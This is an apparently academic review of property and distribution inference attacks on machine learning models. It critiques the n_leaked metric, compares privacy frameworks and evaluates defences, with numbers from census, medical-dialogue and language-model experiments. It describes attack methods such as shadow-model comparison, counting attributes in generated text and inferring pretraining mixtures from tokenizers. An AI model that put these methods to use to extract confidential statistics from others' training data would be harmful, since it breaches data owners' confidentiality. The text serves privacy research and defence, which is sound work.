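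How serious this is depends on what we want privacy to mean. A defender of differential privacy can answer that the attacker learned Bob's value from other people's records and would have learned it even without Bob's record. The same argument applied to Mr. S the smoker, but it is weaker here because the fact concerns only Bob.

From the rival's point of view, the hospital's records are also related in this sense. The rival doesn't know the ratio, so each patient's sex is a clue to the next one's. If the rival considers the candidate ratios equally likely, the probability that a patient is a woman is 35%, but after the rival has seen one woman, the probability for the next patient rises to 41%. The records would be independent if the rival already knew the ratio, which is the secret being protected.

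### How the frameworks compare with n_leaked

| Framework | Guarantee or measurement | Worst case or average | Must the prior be right? | Can the model's owner compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n_leaked | Measurement of one attack | Average over trained models | The score holds only for an attacker with the assumed knowledge | Yes, by training many models |
| Differential privacy | Guarantee for single records | Worst case over datasets and outputs | No prior needed | Yes, from the noise added in training |
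| Pufferfish, attribute and distribution privacy | Guarantee for listed secrets | Worst case over outputs and listed beliefs, average over datasets | The true belief must be on the list or close to it | For simple statistics |
| Summary statistic privacy | Guarantee for one statistic | Best attacker, average over the prior | Yes | For simple families of distributions |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | Either | Worst case over goals, for each output | Yes | Only if the probability of each output is known |
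| Reconstruction robustness | Guarantee for one missing record | Worst case over known records, average over the missing one | The owner's must be; an attacker's errors only weaken the attack | Yes, with differentially private training and a known κ |

The average and the worst case can differ even for a single leaked record. A guess based on one record is only 65% accurate, which corresponds to ε = 0.62. But a woman's record multiplies the odds of "50%" by 2.5, so a mechanism that publishes one random record needs ε = log 2.5 = 0.92. Accuracy averages over revealing and uninformative outputs, while ε depends only on the most revealing one.

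Computation is the hardest of the four points for distribution inference. To apply the guarantees that cover ratios, researchers need the probability of each possible output under each population. They can calculate this for an average height, but nobody can for a realistic neural network.

Naidu raises this objection to Pufferfish and attribute privacy and proposes a bound that an owner can calculate from the classifier:

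$$\text{Adv} \le \Delta_{EO}\cdot W.$$

Here $\Delta_{EO}$ measures unfairness as the largest difference between the rates at which the classifier predicts readmission for women and for men with the same true outcome. *W* is the average change in the share of women between the two populations, taken separately among patients who return and patients who don't. In the hospital example, *W* is 0.3 if the share changes equally in both groups. If the classifier predicts readmission for 80% of the men who return but only 70% of the women who return, and is equally accurate for men and women who don't return, the bound is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which would limit every attack to 51.5% accuracy.

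I don't think the bound can be interpreted that way. $\Delta_{EO}$ is never more than 1, so for distinguishing 50% from 20%, the bound would limit attacks on any classifier, however unfair, to an advantage of 0.3, or 65% accuracy. The KL Divergence Attack reached 89.8% on that pair in the census data. The gap arises because the proof compares how often one fixed model predicts "yes" on the two populations, while the attacker in the game compares models trained on different populations and can query them as often as it likes. The bound does apply to someone who sees a single prediction about a random patient and tries to infer which population the patient came from.

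## Can the measure tell harmful leakage from intended learning, and can it judge a defence?

Suppose the hospital's readmission classifier is perfect, meaning it gives every patient exactly the chance of returning that the hospital's population implies. An attacker wants to know whether 10% or 20% of the hospital's patients come back, and the two possible populations differ only in that share. The classifier gives each patient 2.25 times the odds of returning if the share is 20%, so one query always gives the attacker the right answer, and the attack's n_leaked is infinite.

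But the hospital built the classifier to predict readmission. The formula treats the share of patients who return and the share who are women in the same way, although the hospital wanted to hide only the second.

### What the definition leaves open

Suri and Evans wanted a definition that clearly separates attacks from allowable statistical inference, which they argued earlier frameworks, including Pufferfish, did not provide. Their game does separate questions about a distribution from questions about individual records, and it specifies exactly which two populations the attacker is trying to tell apart.

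The game does not specify whether the answer was meant to be private. The attacker chooses the two populations, and an auditor checking for too few women would play the same game and get the same score as the rival hospital. Someone has to decide separately which facts are confidential. Pufferfish, unlike the game, requires the data owner to list them.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it reveals a general property of a dataset and nothing about a particular person. It makes an exception for joint training in which one participant's data covers only one or a few people. This position is reasonable if only individuals have privacy, though the hospital would still object. The hospital and someone who holds this position could agree on every measured score and still disagree about whether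 there was any harm.

### Three sources of leakage

Hartmann and colleagues ask why models leak facts about their training distribution. Their explanation starts with $\mathbb{E}[Y|X]$, the expected label given the features. In the hospital example, this is the chance that a patient with a given record is readmitted, and a perfect classifier would learn exactly this function.

**The expected label differs between the populations.** Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a shop whose model uses the time of year to predict who will buy a surfboard. Sales go up in June if the customers live in the northern hemisphere and down if they live in the southern. A linear model therefore learns different coefficients in the two cases, so a competitor can tell from them where the customers live, and can tell more clearly when the model is better.

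Whether this applies to the share of women depends on whether the records include sex. In the earlier example, 20% of men and 10% of women return. If the classifier can see each patient's sex, a perfect one predicts 20% for men and 10% for women whatever the mix, and so reveals nothing about the mix. Deleting the sex column creates a leak if the other fields give no clue to sex, because a perfect classifier then predicts 15% for everyone in the half-female population and 18% for everyone in the population that is 20% female.

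**The model has the wrong inductive bias.** Inductive bias means the assumptions built into a model or its training. Suppose the true relationship is $Y = X + 1 + \varepsilon$ in both populations, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, but the trainer fits a line that has to pass through zero. With plenty of data, the fitted slope is

$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}.$$

If $X$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in one population, the slope there is 1.5. If every value of $X$ is twice as large in the other population, the slope is 1.25. The populations follow the same rule, but the model makes up for its missing constant differently in each. (Hartmann and colleagues' derivation multiplies the extra term by the scaling factor where it should divide. Their conclusion that the slopes differ still holds here, though it fails if $X$ is symmetric around zero.)

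**The training set is finite.** Now let the trainer fit the right kind of line. The slope is correct on average in both populations, but it varies from one training set to the next, with variance

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ the number of records and $s^2$ the sample variance of the feature. Doubling every value of $X$ cuts this variance to a quarter, so a slope far from the true one points to the population with smaller values.

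Both variances shrink to zero as the training set grows, as Hartmann and colleagues note, but their ratio stays at four. If the errors are roughly normal, an attacker who knows the true slope and sees the fitted one exactly is right about 66% of the time, whether the model was trained on a thousand records or a million. More data helps only against an attacker who has to estimate the true slope or who sees the model's output with limited precision. The formal game gives the attacker the base distribution, and therefore the true slope.

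### Which of these can a trainer fix?

To test each source separately, Hartmann and colleagues generated records with four random features and labelled them with a random neural network. They then trained networks of the same design on these records and attacked the trained networks.

When the two populations had slightly different labelling networks, the attacks became more accurate as the networks moved further apart. Stopping the training early, which left the models with a poorer fit, made the attacks less accurate. In another experiment, the labelling network stayed the same, only the average of the features changed, and early stopping was used to imitate a wrong inductive bias. The attacks then estimated the population's parameter more accurately when the fit was poor, so early stopping increased leakage in this experiment but reduced it in the first.

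Raising the number of training records from 512 to 2,048 made the estimates less accurate. The two-candidate versions were less informative because the white-box attack was almost always right. The candidates differed so much that a single leaked record would have identified the population 92% of the time.

A trainer can often improve a model by fixing a wrong inductive bias, and usually by adding data. The trainer should fix the bias first, because adding records to the model that lacks the constant only makes the slopes of 1.5 and 1.25 easier to tell apart.

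A difference in the expected label is harder to hide, because doing so generally makes the model's predictions less accurate. The trainer can keep only the features whose relationship to the label is the same in both populations. Hartmann and colleagues suggest causal learning for this, because causes should work the same way everywhere while other correlations vary.

They tested it in their simulation with four parties, where the attacker tries to tell whether one party contributed data. One feature caused the label, and the label caused a second feature, with a different amount of noise for each party. An ordinary model used both features, a second used only the cause, and a third used invariant risk minimization. This method looks for a representation on which the same predictor works best for every party. The attacks did much worse on the model that used only the cause. Invariant risk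 minimization protected almost as well against white-box attacks, and less well but still substantially against black-box attacks.

Both protected models predicted less accurately on data like the training data, but more accurately when the correlation with the second feature was reversed. This was a simulation with two features and a known causal structure. Causal learning wouldn't solve the hospital's problem with the deleted sex column, because the relevant cause is missing from the data.

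### Hiding everything except the task

A more ambitious goal is to reveal what the task requires and nothing else. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* studies this goal when a person sends a service a processed version of their own record, such as a numerical summary of a photograph. The service needs the summary $Z$ to predict a label $Y$, but could also use it to infer another attribute $S$.

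The label itself may already say something about $S$, and the paper calls this the fundamental leakage. It measures only what the summary adds:

$$\log_2\frac{\Pr[S \text{ guessed correctly from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[S \text{ guessed correctly from } Y \text{ alone}]}.$$

The leakage of the summary is the largest factor by which it can improve guesses of any attribute for someone who already knows the label. The paper measures usefulness in the same way, by how much the summary improves guesses of the label over always naming the most common one. It proves that the leakage is at least as large as the usefulness. For example, if two labels are equally common and the summary raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, its usefulness is 1.8. There must then be attributes for which the summary improves guesses by a factor of 1.8, or arbitrarily close to it, even for someone who already knows the label.

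The proof assumes that the number of possible records is finite and that every label has some chance of being correct for every record. The second assumption is plausible for subjective labels such as "attractive". It fails if the record determines the label with certainty, in which case the person could send just the label. The theorem also doesn't identify which attribute leaks, and it may be a contrived one that nobody cares about.

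The paper's experiments suggest that ordinary attributes leak too. In tests on photographs of faces with 12 labelled attributes, every task had at least one attribute whose leakage exceeded the summary's usefulness. For example, a model trained to detect smiles helped to reveal whether the person was white. Training the models to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced that leak, but another attribute's leakage then exceeded that limit.

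All of this concerns attributes of one person's record, so it doesn't prove that a classifier must reveal the share of women in its training population. The idea of fundamental leakage could still be useful there, because one could run the same attack on the released model and on a perfect predictor, and count only the difference as avoidable. Nobody has a perfect predictor for hospital data, but Hartmann and colleagues had one in their synthetic experiments because they built the networks that produced the labels. Even this comparison would not identify harm, since the perfect predictor is itself the source of the leak when the sex column has been deleted.

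### Adding noise

Suri and colleagues tested several defences against their KL Divergence Attack, which compares a model's predictions with those of shadow models. The table shows their results, in percent, for inferring the share of women in Census19. The last column averages over ten pairs of ratios, for which a guess based on one leaked record would be right 65% of the time.

| Defence | Accuracy at the model's own task | Attack accuracy, 50% against 20% women | Attack accuracy, average |
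|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 89.8 | 82.5 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 1 | 77.0 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 0.12 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| Flipping 20% of the labels | 77.3 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Flipping 40% of the labels | 74.9 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Under-sampling to 50% women | 77.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Over-sampling to 50% women | 77.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |

Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of each record, looks like a good defence here. At ε = 1, it lowers task accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduces the success of the attack that distinguishes 50% from 20% to about the level of one leaked record. Oddly, the stronger guarantee of ε = 0.12 protects less.

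In these tests, however, the attacker had trained its shadow models without noise. When it trained them with the same noise as the defended models, its average accuracy rose to 86.4% at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, both higher than against undefended models. Suri and colleagues attribute most of the apparent protection to the mismatch between the shadow models and the defended models. Organisations that release differentially private models often publish ε, which would let a real attacker avoid this mismatch.

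They don't explain why the noisy models leaked more than the undefended ones. One possibility is that noise pushes a network towards simpler behaviour, since linear models were the easiest to attack in their other experiments.

Average n_leaked would still make the noise at ε = 1 seem to help against this attacker, because of the averaging problem described earlier.

Flipping labels at random had a smaller effect, and how much it harmed the model's performance depended on the task. On the celebrity photographs, flipping 20% of labels reduced the attack's average accuracy from 85.3% to 78.3%, while flipping 40% left the model barely better than guessing at its own task. On the hand X-rays, the attack still averaged 95.7% after 20% of labels were flipped.

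Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs, made the photograph models leak slightly more at moderate strength. At the highest strength, the attack's success fell from 85.3% to 58.9%, but the model's accuracy at detecting smiles also fell, from 91.6% to 75.7%.

### Does a worse model leak less?

Suri and colleagues found a positive correlation, above 0.55, between a model's task accuracy and its average n_leaked. They conclude that most defences that seem to work do so by making models learn the distribution less well.

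They also tracked leakage during training. In most cases it was already high after one epoch (one pass through the data), before the model was good at its task. On the celebrity photographs it rose further, then fell once the model began to overfit (fit peculiarities of its training records). Stopping early is therefore a poor defence, and training for too long makes membership inference easier. The published curve varies the training time of the target models. If the attacker's shadow models did not train for equally long, some of the late fall could come from another mismatch between the two.

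Model quality doesn't predict leakage reliably enough to tell us what effect a defence will have. The Census19 models with the strongest privacy noise were less accurate than the undefended ones, yet a matched attacker did better against them. Hartmann and colleagues' experiments with early stopping show why a worse model can leak either less or more. A poor fit hides a difference in the expected label, but it can expose a difference in the features.

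### Re-sampling to a fixed ratio

If the hospital knows it wants to hide the share of women, it can change that share before training. Under-sampling discards records from the larger group until the two groups are equal, and over-sampling repeats records from the smaller group. In the table, both methods make the attack no better than random guessing at telling a 50% share from a 20% share, and they lower task accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the X-rays, they reduced the attack's average accuracy from 99.8% to about 60%.

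An attacker who knows about the defence can do better. Suri and colleagues let the attacker under-sample its own training data in the same way, and its average accuracy on Census19 rose from 56.7% to 80.4%. It rose to 64.7% on the celebrity photographs and fell to 50% on the X-rays.

Another attack used membership inference to estimate how many records the trainer discarded, but it was too weak to be a useful test. With 100 known records of each sex, its squared error on Census19 was about 4.6, while always answering "50%" would have given an error of 0.1.

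The size of the training set may explain why copying the defence worked on Census19. Suppose the hospital has 3,200 records. If 20% are from women, under-sampling leaves 640 women and 640 men, or 1,280 records. If half are from women, under-sampling keeps all 3,200. An attacker who under-samples the shadow models' training data in the same way can detect this difference in size.

The hospital can avoid this by always training on, say, 500 women and 500 men chosen at random. If women's records have the same distribution in both candidate populations, and men's do too, then the training set also has the same distribution in either case. No attack on the model can then do better than guessing, unless the hospital has fewer than 500 women, which is very unlikely.

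This guarantee is unusually strong, but it covers only one property and requires the hospital to throw away more than two thirds of its data. The method can't help a hospital with almost no women, and it can make predictions worse for the real population. For example, with the sex column deleted, a classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men predicts a 15% chance of return where the true rate may be 18%. On the X-rays, Suri and colleagues also found that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, changed by as much as 20% in opposite directions for different groups.

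### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu proposes a defence for models that are already trained. The owner of a model trained on one population, such as men, trains it further on the other, with a penalty for violating equalised odds. This fairness condition requires the model to predict "yes" equally often for men and women with the same true outcome. The owner mixes in some of the original data to preserve what the model learned from it.

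Naidu measures leakage as the gap between a model's accuracy on the two groups.

| Data and groups | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| Census income, race | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| German credit applicants, sex | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Face photographs, race | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Online biographies, sex | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Criminal defendants, race | 2.0% | 3.4% |

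On the census data, accuracy on the original group fell from 79.6% to 75.7% in the experiment on sex and from 79.7% to 71.1% in the one on race. Differentially private training left the gap for sex at 13% to 14%.

Naidu credits the fairness penalty for the improvement, and supports this with the bound discussed earlier, which limits an attacker's advantage to the remaining unfairness multiplied by the difference between the populations. But in the experiment on sex, most of the improvement came from further training on data that included women, which reduced the gap from 14.3% to 4.2% without any penalty.

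A very strong penalty cut the unfairness to 1.3% but left a gap of 10.8%, well above the supposed limit. Naidu explains that the limit applies to differences in how often the model predicts "yes", while accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is in each group.

A small accuracy gap is weak evidence of protection. When Naidu compared populations that were 90% and 10% male, the gap was at most 1.6% even without the defence, yet Suri and colleagues' attack could distinguish census populations that were much more alike with high accuracy. Naidu acknowledges not having tried stronger attacks. The main experiments also start from only one of the two populations, so they don't test whether an attacker could distinguish a model trained on men and then fine-tuned on women from one trained in the opposite order, which is the question in the distribution inference game.

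### What a fair test would hold constant

A defence can easily look good against the attack it was designed for. Huang and colleagues adjust a medical language model after training so that one chosen attack's estimate of the share of female patients matches a target, such as a publicly known average. They considered a stronger goal, making every attack produce the same result as it would on a model actually trained at the target ratio. They set it aside because the owner would need such a model for comparison, and they say there is no reason to expect one defence to align all attacks. They argue, however, that changing the share of female patients in the output should also disrupt attacks based on word frequencies.

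A fair test would apply the defence to models from both candidate populations and tell the attacker exactly how the defence works. The attacker would then train its shadow models with the same defence. It should have as many shadow models and reference records as it had against the undefended models. The pair of ratios should also stay the same, so that n_leaked and accuracy agree on whether the defence helped.

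The test should also control for accuracy. If a defence lowers task accuracy by two percentage points, the experimenters should compare the defended model with an undefended one whose accuracy is just as low for some ordinary reason, such as being smaller. If the two leak equally, the owner could have had the same protection without the defence. Suri and colleagues matched the attacker to the defence when they tested privacy noise and under-sampling, but they did not include this control.

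A defence that passes a test has only withstood the attacks in that test. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) reports that its own method for encoding sensitive data showed significant leakage in one of eight settings, compared with two for differential privacy, but warns that a failed attack doesn't prove that every population statistic is hidden. Training on a fixed number of women and men avoids this problem for one statistic, the proportion of each in the population, because the argument for it also covers untried attacks.

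## Can the measure serve as a benchmark for large and generative models?

Nearly all the published n_leaked scores come from models small enough to train by the thousand. If the hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' messages and wants the same kind of score, the first obstacle is the amount of compute required.

### What a score costs

Computing n_leaked for two candidate distributions requires specifying both, choosing a property that has a formula, and assuming that leaked records would be independent of each other. It also requires measuring how often the attack succeeds, which takes many trained models. Suri and Evans used 1,000 target models and 800 shadow models per distribution, or 3,600 models for one pair of ratios.

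Language models take far more computation to train. For their 2025 benchmark PropInfer, Huang and colleagues needed 1.5 to 3 hours on two graphics processors to fine-tune one model on 6,500 medical dialogues. Generating the text for their more demanding attack would take another 6 to 15 processor-hours per model at the speeds they report. Doing both 3,600 times would take one processor between four and nine years. A large laboratory could manage that for one pair of ratios and a small model, but few academic groups could.

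Repeating the experiment for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would take far too much computation. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a review of what developers disclose, cites a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for Llama 3.1. Multiplying that by 3,600 gives about 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) calls membership attacks that rely on many shadow models computationally infeasible for today's largest models, and the same limit applies here.

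An attacker can run out of data for shadow models before running out of money to train them. PropInfer gives the attacker 14,791 dialogues, of which about 5,250 should come from male patients if the split was random. A shadow model trained on 6,500 dialogues, 20% of them from women, needs 5,200 from men. The shadow models at that ratio therefore share nearly all their male dialogues, so training a thousand of them would add little variety.

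Huang and colleagues trained three target models at each of three ratios, too few to measure distinguishing accuracy. Even if an attack correctly told 30% from 50% for all six models, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 61%, about the accuracy one leaked record gives. They instead measured how far the attacker's estimate was from the true share, which yields useful information from every model.

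### Converting PropInfer's errors

PropInfer covers three base models (Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3), each fine-tuned in the two ways described earlier: on whole dialogues or on the doctors' answers alone. The dialogues come from ChatDoctor, a public collection. Llama-1 and Pythia are older than ChatDoctor, so they can't have been pretrained on it, but Llama-3 might have been.

The generation attack counts the women in texts the model generates. The attacker collects 2,000 texts for each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and has GPT-4o label the patient's sex in each text. The word-frequency attack also needs 35 to 42 shadow models.

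Huang and colleagues don't report the number of leaked records, but they give the average error and its spread across the three models at each ratio, which are enough to compute the squared error. The table shows the average error in percentage points and the equivalent number of leaked dialogues. The counts use the correction derived earlier, which subtracts the score of an attacker who always answers "50%" and is off by 13.3 points on average.

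| Fine-tuned on | Attack | Llama-1 | Pythia | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogues | Generation | 2.6 points, 140 records | 3.8 points, 100 records | 1.1 points, 800 records |
| Whole dialogues | Word frequency | 3.3 points, 32 records | 4.4 points, 29 records | 3.9 points, 74 records |
| Answers only | Generation | 17.8 points, none | 26.8 points, none | 14.5 points, none |
| Answers only | Word frequency | 8.5 points, 13 records | 13.1 points, none | 8.8 points, 12 records |

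"None" means that the squared error was no lower than the blind guess's. The other counts are rough because each comes from nine models. The 800 could plausibly be anything from about 240 to 1,700, and the difference between 140 and 100 is not meaningful. The true shares were exact for each training set, so someone drawing real dialogues from the 6,500 without repeats would need closer to 700 than 800.

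Models trained on whole dialogues leak much more than any model in the census experiments. This is because a generator that perfectly imitated its training distribution would give the attacker a new record with every text. The attack's n_leaked would then equal the number of texts requested, up to the size of the training set. Llama-3 comes close to this, since the attack's error was below 2 points with 500 generated texts, and 500 real dialogues would give an average error of about 1.7. A good generator's score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of queries.

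For Llama-1 trained on whole dialogues, the word-frequency attack had zero error on all three models with a target ratio of 50%, so the uncorrected formula gives infinitely many records. The test setup may help explain the zero error. All three target ratios are among the seven used to train the attacker's shadow models, and the attack uses decision trees, which tend to return values from their training data. A target ratio outside those seven, such as 43%, would be a harder test.

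### What the base model already knew

The rival can download the same base model the hospital started from, so the rival's prior knowledge includes that model's original output, such as Llama-1's 64% women.

For medical diagnoses, Huang and colleagues measured this directly by running the generation attack on the base models before fine-tuning. The table gives their results for Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues. The results are converted to records, with no baseline subtracted.

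| Main complaint | True share | Error, base model | Error, fine-tuned model | Records, base model | Records, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 3.5 points | 0.6 points | 41 | 1,080 |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 4.6 points | 1.8 points | 51 | 320 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 10.3 points | 4.6 points | 9 | 45 |

The formula gives a score of up to 51 leaked records to a model that was never trained on the hospital's data. Fine-tuning clearly added information in all three rows, but in other cases it didn't. For mental disorders, Pythia's error was 1.84 points before fine-tuning and 1.88 afterwards. The fine-tuned model still scores about 130 records, even though the attacker would have done as well with the original model.

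The most extreme case comes from a baseline attack in which Huang and colleagues asked the model for the percentage. For digestive disorders, the fine-tuned Llama-1's answer was off by 0.18 points and didn't vary between the three models. For this result, the formula gives about 34,000 leaked records, out of a training set of 50,000. The small error was almost certainly luck, because the same model was off by about 8 points for mental disorders and 9 for childbirth.

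One repair is to give the attacker who holds records the base model too, and subtract the base model's own score. This lowers 1,080 to about 1,040 and Pythia's 130 to zero. A stronger check is to train models at several true shares and see whether the estimates change accordingly. The gender experiments did this, but the diagnosis experiments used only one share per diagnosis, so a constant estimate that happens to be close to that share can still look like a leak.

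Not knowing the base model can matter just as much. Huang and colleagues had an attacker build shadow models from Llama-3 and attack Llama-1. For models trained only on answers, the attacker's error rose from about 7 points to 20.2 when the true share was 30%, and to 20.0 when it was 70%. Always answering "50%" would give an error of 20 points in both cases.

### Defences for text

Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a fine-tuned model's output towards 50% women, using two standard methods for training a model on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts to favour one of each pair. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards texts as the model produces them. On Llama-1 trained on whole dialogues, DPO raised the generation attack's error from 3.5 to 17.4 points, and GRPO raised it to 13.6. The word-frequency attack's error rose from 3.3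 to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO, still well below the blind guess's error of 13.3.

An error above the blind guess's can mean that the defence overshoots and leaves the model producing fewer women when there were more in the training data. This isn't extra protection, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could use it. Results on reworded prompts hint at such a reversal. Before the defence, "his" became rarer as the true share of women rose (a correlation of −0.93), but after DPO it became more common (+0.54). Nine models are too few to be sure.

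The same study steered the model towards a 5% share for each of two diagnoses at once. Digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the data, and the defences raised the attack's error on them from 0.8 points to between 4 and 5. Mental disorders made up 5.1%, almost exactly the target, so DPO cut the attack's error from 2.9 points to 0.6. The model had only moved to the public figure that the hospital chose, but in leaked records the change looks like a jump from 60 to 1,600.

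*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) protects the text itself before release. The method picks a nearby but different mix of attributes and has a language model rewrite each text to fit that mix. In a test on 3,000 tweets released this way, an attacker used a language model to label each tweet and then counted the labels. Going from the weakest protection to the strongest raised the attacker's error from about 1 percentage point to 10, while a combined usefulness score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Whatever the true share, at most 2,500 leaked records would give an error of 1 point, and at most 25 would give an error of 10 points, whereas releasing the raw tweets leaks 3,000 records. Differentially private synthetic text left the attacker's error low at every setting tested.

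### Images, graphs and pretraining data

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) extended these attacks to generative models, starting with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, allow a simpler attack. In *PriSampler* (2023), the attacker trains a classifier to recognise the property, runs it on generated images and reports the share that have it. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), tests of this attack found every kind of diffusion model and sampling method vulnerable, for both image and tabular data. *PriSampler* also proposes a defence that steers generation to disguise this share.

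The squared-error formula applies to these attacks unchanged if the classifier is accurate. If 20% of the images show women and the classifier is right for 95% of women and 95% of men, it will label 23% of the images as women, and more images won't correct the error. The attack can then be no more accurate than about 180 leaked records. An attacker who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them (subtract 0.05 and divide by 0.9). PropInfer has a milder version of this problem. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on all 100 dialogues checked for sex and on 97% of 200 checked for diagnosis. The "true" shares also came from GPT-4o, so some of its mistakes cancel.

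*Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) measures a property directly on generated graphs, which suggests a way to work around the missing formula for clustering. If a model trains on many separate graphs, each graph can count as one record. The number of records is then the variance of the property between graphs divided by the attack's squared error. This works for any average, but not when there is a single large training graph.

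For pretraining data, researchers usually want to know the mixture of languages or subjects, which developers treat as a trade secret. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates this mixture from the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. A common type of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most frequent pairs of pieces first, so the order of the merges reflects the text it learned from. The method estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training text of every tokenizer studied. That text may differ from the model's training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) also points out that the method gives only the shares of a few broad categories and no information about individual tokens.

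Other methods use text generated by the model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one that infers the mix of training text from the mix of generated text. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) also uses generated text, but warns that the share of code in a model's output may differ from the share in its training data. It rejects adding up membership inference results, partly because those attacks recognise memorised code better than ordinary prose, which would distort the estimated shares.

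These results usually can't be converted because there is no known true answer to compare an estimate with. *What Carries Forward?* found that the developers of Llama 3.1 published only a broad split of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, with no full breakdown by language. If an attacker estimated the share of code to within 2 percentage points, the formula would give about 350 records. It isn't clear whether a record should be a document or a token, and 350 of either seems trivial for information that a company guards closely.

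### Can the other assumptions be repaired?

Text records often come in related groups. If each patient wrote five of the dialogues, then five leaked dialogues from one patient reveal only one patient's sex, so an attack worth 100 independent records is worth 500 dialogues leaked in such groups. Counting patients instead of dialogues fixes this, and is easy for a hospital and possible for tweets with known authors. For web text full of copies and quotations, nobody has a clean way to define an independent record.

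The problem of asking about several properties at once can also be partly fixed. One leaked dialogue reveals both the patient's sex and diagnosis, so the counts for separate properties shouldn't be added. For Llama-3's three diagnoses, matching the total squared error gives about 100 records, mostly because the estimate for childbirth is poor. The separate counts range from 45 to 1,080, so it is better to list them individually.

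Guarantees weaken more. Wang and colleagues limit the factor by which a release can improve the attacker's chance of naming the exact share. At their strongest setting, the factor is 2 for one attribute, but it rises to 2¹¹, or 2,048, for the tweets, where they preserve topic, stance and sentiment together. The share of 3,000 tweets can take 3,001 values, so an attacker who initially thought all of them equally likely could name the correct one up to 68% of the time. This limit also assumes that the language model follows its rewriting instructions perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing. At the next weaker setting, the limit exceeds 100%.

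Unknown candidates are easier to deal with, since an attacker who estimates a share doesn't need to name two candidate shares in advance. But the baseline still depends on which shares were plausible. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on medical calculation problems, of which 3%, 5% or 7% used a particular formula for kidney function. The generation attack was off by 1.04 points on average. Always answering "5%" is off by 1.33 points and scores 177 leaked records. The attack scores at most 437, so it added between 0 and 260 records, and the published averages don't narrow that range. Someone who didn't know whether the share was 5% or 50% would have learned far more from the same answer. Pretraining mixtures are harder still, because the attacker has to list categories that cover all the training data and can't estimate the share of any category they leave out.

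### Records or errors?

The argument for keeping n_leaked is that errors are hard to compare, since the same error corresponds to more leaked records near 50% than near the extremes. As long as someone explains that no patient files got out, an executive who doesn't know what a squared error is can understand that a rival learned as much about the share of women from the chatbot as it would have from a few hundred files.

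The argument for reporting errors is that they don't require independent records or a decision about what counts as a record. They also make a bad attack easier to spot. An attack that is off by 17.8 points when a blind guess is off by 13.3 is clearly worse than guessing, but the uncorrected formula turns the same result into about four leaked records.

Evaluations of language models and image generators should first report the error, alongside the errors of a blind guess and of the untouched base model. A record count is a useful addition if they subtract the better of those two baselines from it and state the number of queries. The two-ratio version is of little use here because it needs thousands of models to produce a loose lower bound. Publishing the estimate for each target model would take no extra work and would let anyone calculate the squared error, which often can't be calculated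 from averages alone.
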